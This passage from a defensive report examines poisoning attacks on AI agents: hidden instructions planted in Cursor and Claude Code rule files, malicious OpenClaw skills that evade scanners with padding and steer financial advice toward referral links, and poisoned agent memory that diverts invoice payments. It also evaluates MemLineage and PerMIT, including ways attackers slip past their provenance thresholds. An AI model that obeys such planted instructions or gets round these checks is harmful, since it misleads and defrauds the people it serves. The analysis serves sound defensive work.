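In May 2026, attackers published 34 malicious packages on npm and the equivalent registries for Python and Rust. The packages stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign*, the packages also used invisible characters to hide instructions in `.cursorrules` and `CLAUDE.md`, the instruction files for Cursor and Claude Code. The attackers also sent pull requests to well-known AI projects such as LangChain, as the Deadbugz account did three months later.

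The security company Socket published a warning on 24 May. Corgea dates the earliest package to 20:20 UTC on 22 May, which would mean the campaign went unnoticed for no more than about two days. Phoenix dates the earliest "artifact" to 19 May, which would make it about five days. Corgea gives a package name and an exact upload time, but Phoenix may be counting something other than a package, such as an account or a repository.

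TrapDoor is the closest of these cases to MemoryTrap, because it poisoned files that load in every session. Removing the packages from the registries would not delete those files from anyone's computer, and it is unclear how many projects still contain them.

### ClawHub

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills for the agent OpenClaw. Koi audited 2,857 of these skills and found that 341 were malicious (The Hacker News, 2026). Of the malicious skills, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite, which was malware that steals data from Macs. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that more than 230 malicious skills were discovered between 27 January and 1 February. It doesn't say how long they had been available.

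ClawHub responded by adding automatic scans. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked.

The company JFrog had publicly disclosed one of them, OmniCogg, in March, but users could still download it in mid-May, six to eleven weeks later. The skill contained a file with 22 megabytes of padding, and many scanners skip very large files. VirusTotal, one of ClawHub's scanners, marked it as clean. ClawHub could have avoided the delay by acting on published warnings, or by holding back any skill that its scanners couldn't read in full.

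Two other skills appeared on 17 May, posing as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They used the same kind of fake requirement as the first wave, more than three months after Koi had described it. ClawHub's audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. Unit 42 found both by the end of the month, so they went unnoticed for two weeks at most. OpenClaw later deleted all five skills and banned the accounts behind them.

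Most malicious ClawHub skills used the agent or its user to install ordinary malware. A fourth skill, money-radar, changed the agent's advice. Each time a user asked a financial question, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and told the agent to use the referral links in the list. The publisher could change the recommendations by editing the list, without updating the skill. Unit 42 gives no publication date for this skill, so it isn't in the table.

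Uninstalling a skill didn't always end the attack, because some skills from the first wave had also scheduled a task on the user's computer that kept the attacker's connection open.

### Why Mandiant's 14 days measure something else

Five of the cases have a known entry date. Deadbugz went unnoticed for at most 1 day, Amazon Q and TrapDoor for at most 5 days each, postmark-mcp for at most 8 and the TradingView skills for at most 14. The median of these upper limits is 5 days, which isn't comparable with Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days for ordinary intrusions in 2025.

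Mandiant measures dwell time separately for each victim, while the figures for the five agent cases are the number of days from publication until anyone noticed. A company that installed postmark-mcp on 20 September and first heard about the backdoor on 10 October would have a dwell time of 20 days, although Koi found the backdoor in eight days or less. If another company installed it on 24 September and read the news the next day, its dwell time would be one day.

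The attackers' aims also differ. Mandiant investigates many intrusions by criminals who want quick results, and a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to demand money. Spies try to remain unnoticed, as do North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for each group. Whoever planted the false supplier note would also want it to stay hidden, so the longer figure is the more natural comparison, but it isn't evidence that poisoned notes last 122 days.

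Victims were also more likely to discover the attack themselves in Mandiant's cases than in the agent cases. Organisations found the first evidence in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, up from 43% a year earlier, and, according to Fixed Intel, an outside party told them in another 34%. Outside researchers found all the agent cases except the change to Amazon Q, which AWS found after outsiders reported a related weakness. No user of a poisoned tool or skill is known to have been the first to find the poison.

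The median time that ordinary intrusions went unnoticed fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, but has since risen to 14. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to some intruders hiding in edge devices, such as routers, which typically lack standard monitoring. Many agents' memories lack it too, so poison in a private memory may well last longer than 14 days on average, but nobody has published enough cases to calculate a figure.

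### Cases that never get a date

Poisonings are recorded only if someone detects them, so the record over-represents those found quickly. Suppose attackers plant ten poisoned items at the start of every month for a year. Victims find half of each batch after one month and the other half after ten months, so the true average is 5.5 months. The average in a record compiled at the end of that year would be lower, because most of the items that take ten months to find would still be undetected.

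At the end of the year, victims have found all 60 of the quick cases. They have found only 15 of the slow ones, from the first three months. The average for the known cases is

$$\frac{60\times 1+15\times 10}{75}=2.8\text{ months},$$

or about half the true average. The gap would be larger if attacks were becoming more common, because more of them would be recent. Any poison that nobody ever finds would be missing from both averages.

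Public packages also get far more scrutiny than private memories. A registry keeps each version with its date, and companies such as Koi, Snyk and Socket make money by searching for malicious changes. Koi could read the code of postmark-mcp without anyone's permission. But only the finance team's own company can search its agent's memory for a false account number, and it may not be looking. This could explain why the table contains no case of a poisoned memory or retrieval store, even if such cases exist.

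Companies can also fix a problem without announcing it. In The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach*, the security researcher Michael Bargury notes that the Amazon Q story came out through the press, and asks whether AWS had silently fixed other intrusions. There is no evidence that it had. Outsiders could reconstruct the Amazon Q case only because GitHub's activity is publicly archived. If a company deletes a poisoned note from an internal agent without disclosing it, there is no such public record.

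### Are these attacks common?

The ClawHub figures are the best evidence of poisoning in practice. The number of malicious skills had risen from 341 to 824 by the 16 February update to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026). Unit 42 cites a separate analysis by Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it examined from the platform's first few weeks. Microsoft has also observed poisoned tool descriptions and planted recommendations.

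IT Pro quotes the opposite view on memory poisoning from David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia. He thinks organisations still have time to prepare because the people using this technique so far are mainly researchers. Kutscher similarly doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and says the vast majority of successful intrusions still come from basic human and systemic failures. But Kutscher's comment is mostly about attackers who use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks on agents.

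The two views are compatible because they are mostly about different attacks. Malicious skills are common on at least one public marketplace, but a malicious listing doesn't mean that an agent was poisoned, and most of the skills in Koi's first count delivered ordinary malware. Unit 42 also found that one publisher had put the same payload in most of its skills, so there are fewer attackers than malicious skills. The marketplace grew from 2,857 to more than 10,700 skills between Koi's two counts, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to less than 8%. The companies that publish these counts also sell protection against the threat, and Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's product among its own.

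Kasabji is probably right that memory poisoning is much rarer than malicious skills, because planting a useful memory takes more effort than uploading a skill that installs malware. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence for his view. Rob O'Connor, a security chief at the IT company Insight, warns in the same article that the effects of memory poisoning may not become visible for weeks or months. By then, the affected company may no longer have the email or web page that the false memory came from.

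## How is a poisoned agent contained and cleaned, and how fast must that be?

When the clerk in the invoice example deleted the false supplier note on day 31, the agent could still prepare payments using the copy in its summary. The deletion also destroyed evidence of when and how the note had arrived.

### The order of response

Microsoft lists controls for its poisoned invoice agent but gives no order or time limits for using them. The invoice case suggests the following order, which stops further harm first and delays deletion until the evidence is saved.

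1. Suspend risky actions. Someone blocks payments, deletions and outgoing messages, and cancels any that the agent has already scheduled. This takes minutes if each tool has its own switch and a person on duty may use it. If the only option is to shut down the whole agent, people will probably want more proof first.
2. Disconnect the poisoned memory, document source or tool. The team also has to end any running sessions, because a note stays in their context after the memory goes offline. Other agents that share the same memory are easy to overlook.
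3. Revoke credentials if the agent may have leaked them or a malicious tool may have stolen them. The false supplier note doesn't call for new passwords, but the TrapDoor packages would. This is slow when several systems share a key, because someone has to update them all.
4. Preserve logs and memory. The team copies the memory, its index, the session records and the tool definitions, and pauses automatic summaries and expiry so that they don't change the evidence. Delays arise when outside suppliers hold some of the records. A second person can start this during the first step.
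5. Trace what the poison touched, back to its source and forward to every note, payment and message it influenced. This can take days if nobody logged which memories the agent received.
6. Remove the original and everything derived from it. Rewording makes the copies hard to find.
7. Restore from a clean state. This depends on having a copy from before the poison arrived.
8. Test again with simulated tools, using the request that triggered the harm. The team should also ask ordinary questions, because Yang and colleagues found that poisoning made three of five memory systems worse at recalling harmless history. If nobody knows the trigger, a clean result is weak evidence.

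Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, which should make the third step easier. In its finance scenario, the agent reads vendor records with the analyst's permissions, so cutting off the agent's access could also lock out the analyst.

### Why deleting one entry can fail

Gao and colleagues restored more than 90% of corrupted answers by deleting the poisoned entries, but they knew exactly which entries those were, while the clerk knew about only one.

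Deleting every poisoned note isn't always enough. If the supplier's false email is still in the mailbox, the agent can read it again and save a new note. If the memory system rebuilds its summaries from old session records, it can recreate a deleted summary. The team therefore has to block or remove the source, then clean the session records, and only then rebuild the summaries and the search index.

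Snapshots of the agent's memory can help find the original poisoned entries. Yang and colleagues identify them in MemoryDojo by comparing the memory just before and just after the poisoned session. A company could do the same, but nightly snapshots would show a whole day's changes instead of one session's. The comparison also wouldn't reveal copies made later.

### What a rollback needs and what it loses

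A rollback replaces the whole memory with an earlier copy, so nobody has to find each poisoned entry. But the copy must predate the first poisoned entry, so the date that entry arrived has to be known. If the finance team dated the attack from the bad payment on day 14, it might restore the copy from day 13, which already contained the note from day 0.

The company may have no clean copy left. If it keeps nightly snapshots for 30 days, the last one taken before day 0 would have expired by day 29, two days before the clerk found the note.

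When the snapshots exist, a binary search can find the entry date quickly. Suppose the company has 32 snapshots, the latest contains the note, and the note never disappeared after it arrived. The team can check the middle snapshot, discard half of the range and repeat, which finds the first poisoned snapshot in five checks. The search can give too late a date if an earlier version of the note used different words.

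Logs can also help if the agent saves memories through a tool call. In one of Leong's tests, the logs of 37 successful attacks showed a save followed by an outgoing message, and all 37 had saved the attacker's text. The same pattern appeared in about two-thirds of harmless sessions, so it is a poor alarm. An investigator who already has the false account number can search the saved text for it, so the harmless matches matter much less.

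Even a rollback to the right date loses good data. If the invoice agent saves one note in each of its 40 daily sessions, going back 36 days removes 1,440 notes to get rid of a few bad ones. The team could restore the old copy and add back later notes that pass a check, but a check that wrongly rejects 15% of clean notes would still lose about 216 of them. A memory rollback also doesn't undo payments the agent has already made, emails it has sent or changes it has made to other systems.

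### MemLineage: recording where each note came from

The team could trace and remove derived entries much faster if every entry had a reliable record of its origins. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) proposes two such records. A digital signature shows who wrote an entry and reveals any later change to it. A list of "parents" shows which earlier entries were in the model's context when it wrote the new one, and gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry.

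The system also gives each entry a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). For a new entry $c$ with parents $P_c$, the rule is

$$\text{trust}(c)=\max_{p\in P_c}\mathbf{1}[w(p,c)>\tau]\cdot\text{trust}(p).$$

Here $w(p,c)$ is the weight of parent $p$, $\tau$ is a threshold, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the weight exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. An entry therefore gets the highest risk level among the parents whose weight exceeds the threshold. The false email has level 3, so the note taken from it and the summary of that note also get level 3. The agent can still use the summary to answer a question about deliveries, but a check stops the account number from reaching the payment tool.

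Ouyang and Hou prove that the untrusted label survives any number of rewrites if every link in the chain has a weight above the threshold. They built the links to block actions, but an investigator could also follow them from the false email to every entry derived from it. Deletion adds a marker to the log and keeps the original record, so the team could remove a note from use without losing proof that it existed.

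#### When the agent saves the poison itself

A signature alone gives little protection when the agent saves a malicious statement in the normal way, because the agent did write the note and the signature is valid. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, signatures alone stopped poison from an unregistered writer, but not poison saved under the agent's own name or passed through a summary. The full system stopped all three.

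That result depends on recording the right parents. If the list is empty or every weight is too low, the rule treats the new entry as trusted. Three tests in which the attacker knew the system's design show how this can happen:

- The agent saved a note without listing its untrusted parent.
- The untrusted parent had a weight of only 0.20, and the threshold was 0.3.
- The agent rewrote the text five times, and each link was weaker than the last. The fifth weight was $0.9\times0.7^4=0.22$, which was again below 0.3.

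The malicious action went through all three times. Stricter settings stopped it each time, but one of those settings also blocked a legitimate reminder that had no parent because the user had written it directly. Ouyang and Hou leave the choice of setting to the company. For an agent that makes payments, blocking is the safer default, since someone can confirm a genuine reminder.

A simple way to avoid overlooking links is to count everything the agent retrieved as a full parent of the note it saves, but this makes clean-up harder. Suppose a shared memory handles 200 sessions a day, each session saves one note, and 38% of sessions retrieve the poison, the rate for A-MEM in MemoryDojo's filled memories. After ten days, about 760 new notes would have a poisoned parent, although most might contain nothing harmful. Notes derived from those would add to the total.

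The evidence from real models is limited. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as about 16%.

Ouyang and Hou also point out that stopping an attack doesn't necessarily let the agent finish the user's task. They tested six banking tasks on an agent they had deliberately made gullible. With no defence, all six attacks succeeded and the agent completed two of the user's tasks. Blocking the bad calls stopped every attack, but the agent still completed only two tasks. When the software replaced the attacker's values with trusted ones, the agent completed four. Those trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, so a company would need an equally reliable source, such as its vendor master list.

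### PerMIT: approval before the agent can read

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and doesn't let the main agent read untrusted memory until a user, or a model acting for the user, has approved the exact text.

A separate model with no tools searches the untrusted memory and gives the agent only a reference to what it finds. In the invoice case, the agent would prepare a payment using this reference instead of the account number. Before the payment tool ran, the software would display the actual number, its source and the analyst's request. If the analyst accepted, the software would save an approved copy of the number for use with that tool.

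The design has two main guarantees:

- Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool.
- Poison can influence the agent only through what the approval system displays. If two runs have the same typed input, random choices, schedule and complete display record, the agent behaves the same way in both, however much the hidden memory differs.

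Jiang and colleagues checked the proofs for the single-user design with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The first guarantee depends on each approval reflecting what the user intended, and neither guarantee ensures that an approved value is true. If the analyst approves the false account number, the payment goes through without violating either guarantee.

The approval also isn't tied to a task, a date or the other details of the call, so the agent could use the same account number months later to pay a different supplier without asking again. Jiang and colleagues describe expiring approvals as a possible extension, but their proof doesn't cover them.

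The approved copy is separate from the untrusted original, so it stays in use after the original is deleted. If the analyst approved a false statement for reading only, the agent can also repeat it in its own notes. Those notes can't authorise a payment, but they can still influence the agent's answers. A team cleaning up would have to remove the original, the approved copy and any notes based on it.

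#### Test results and false rejections

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which poison planted in one session is meant to steal private data in a later one. No attack succeeded when a language model made the approval decisions. But only 0–10% succeeded even when the software approved everything, so most of the protection in this test came from other parts of the system. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models were good at recognising poison.

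The approval models also rejected harmless values. Each of the four main models rejected 9–14% of them when checking its own work. Two small Qwen models rejected 8–32%, and the larger one wasn't consistently better. The study didn't measure how long people would take to make these decisions.

#### Removing poison from a shared memory

PerMIT also lets users share entries. Once enough users approve an entry, others can use it without a new check. A valid rejection suspends this shortcut, but earlier approvals still hold for the users who gave them.

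In the tested settings, permanent removal needs 12 further rejections from later users who come across the entry. A community of 12 agents can't supply enough reviewers, and even a large one may take a long time if few users need the entry. This threshold protects useful knowledge from malicious complaints, but a company that has confirmed an attack would need an administrator who can remove the entry immediately.

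### How many tasks can one poisoned memory affect?

A rough estimate of the number of affected tasks is

$$\text{sessions per day}\times\text{exposure window in days}\times\text{later-task reach}.$$

Suppose several agents share one memory and handle 200 sessions a day, with one task in each. In A-MEM's filled memories, poison reached 4.66% of later tasks. At that rate, it would reach about 93 tasks in a ten-day exposure window (200 × 10 × 0.0466) and about 9 in a one-day window. The traffic and both windows are assumptions.

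The benchmark rate may not apply to a real agent. Yang and colleagues' runs had at most 60 task sessions, less than a third of one day's traffic here, so the ten-day estimate extends far beyond their data. The rate also depends on the agent's work and on what its memory already holds. In the single-setting tests, A-MEM's rates were 21.02% with plain poison and 44.01% with optimised poison, which would mean about 420 and 880 affected tasks over the same ten days.

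The successes were also concentrated in 31.45% of A-MEM's runs, so a company might have no affected tasks or several times the estimate.

The formula counts dwell time and containment time equally, though the harm can be spread unevenly between them. In the invoice case, cutting containment from five days to one hour would have shortened the 36-day exposure window by only about 14%, but it would have stopped one of the two bad payments, the one the agent prepared on day 35.

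### When one action does all the harm

Reducing bad answers from 93 to 9 would be a big improvement for an agent that recommends products, but if an agent can transfer the company's cash or delete its only copy of a database, the first activation may do all the harm.

If each task has an independent chance $p$ of activating the poison, the chance of at least one activation in $n$ tasks is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 4.66%, the chance passes 50% after 15 tasks and 95% after 63. If the 200 daily sessions are spread evenly over eight hours, 15 tasks take about 36 minutes and 63 take about two and a half hours. To keep the chance below 5%, the team would have to contain the poison after a single task, or within about two and a half minutes.

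The tasks aren't really independent. For 21 later tasks, the average in MemoryDojo, this formula predicts at least one success in about 63% of runs, twice the share observed for A-MEM. A real team might therefore have more time, but it couldn't rely on that, and a supplier's phone call weeks later would still be much too late.

Such an agent needs limits that work before anyone knows about the poison. The payment tool could accept only accounts on a vendor list that the agent can't edit. A deletion tool could move files to a folder they can be restored from, and the company could keep backups that the agent can't reach. A waiting period for payments to new accounts would also help, but only if someone uses the time to phone the supplier on a number the company already has.

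Human approval works only if the approver has independent information, which the clerk in the invoice case lacked. An approval screen should show the account number from the vendor master list next to the one the agent wants to use.

### Official guidance

Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* recommends logging every time a memory is created, read, changed or deleted, along with who did it, when, and where the information came from. It also advises companies to track where each memory spreads, keep enough history for investigations and rollbacks, and let users delete memories one at a time or in bulk. These records would speed up steps 4 to 7, but Microsoft warns that companies have to balance them against storage costs and privacy.

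Microsoft lists the mean time to detect and remediate memory poisoning as a measure of success, but it doesn't set a target. A company that uses this measure should report detection and remediation separately. In the invoice case, detection took 31 days and removal another nine, so reporting only the 40-day total would hide that most of the delay came before anyone knew about the problem. The company should also say whether remediation means containment, which came on day 36 in that case, or full removal, which came on day 40.

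Government guidance focuses more on limiting what an agent can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends safeguards outside the model to restrict its actions, and logs that can reveal an attack. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends limiting agents' autonomy and their access to tools and data, and requiring human approval at set points. Both approaches suit agents that can do serious harm in one step.

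### Legal reporting deadlines

A poisoned agent can also trigger a legal duty to report. The deadline depends on the harm, the type of organisation and the country. It is usually counted from when the organisation learns of the incident or makes a decision about it, rather than from when the poison arrived.

| Rule | Applies to | First deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours, where feasible | Becoming aware of a personal data breach |
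| EU NIS2 Directive | Many essential and important organisations | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Becoming aware of a significant incident |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware | Classifying the incident as major |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rules | Companies that file US annual reports | 4 business days | Deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material |

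Under GDPR, a breach includes the unauthorised alteration of personal data as well as its disclosure, so a false note about a person might count even if no data leaked. The organisation doesn't have to notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

If the false supplier note counted as a reportable breach and the company became aware of it on day 31, the notice would be due on day 34, two days before containment and six before removal. GDPR allows an organisation to report in stages, so it can send what it knows while the tracing continues. A supplier that processes the data on the company's behalf must notify the company without undue delay, and contracts often set a fixed deadline.

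In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches, so companies should check which rules are in force.
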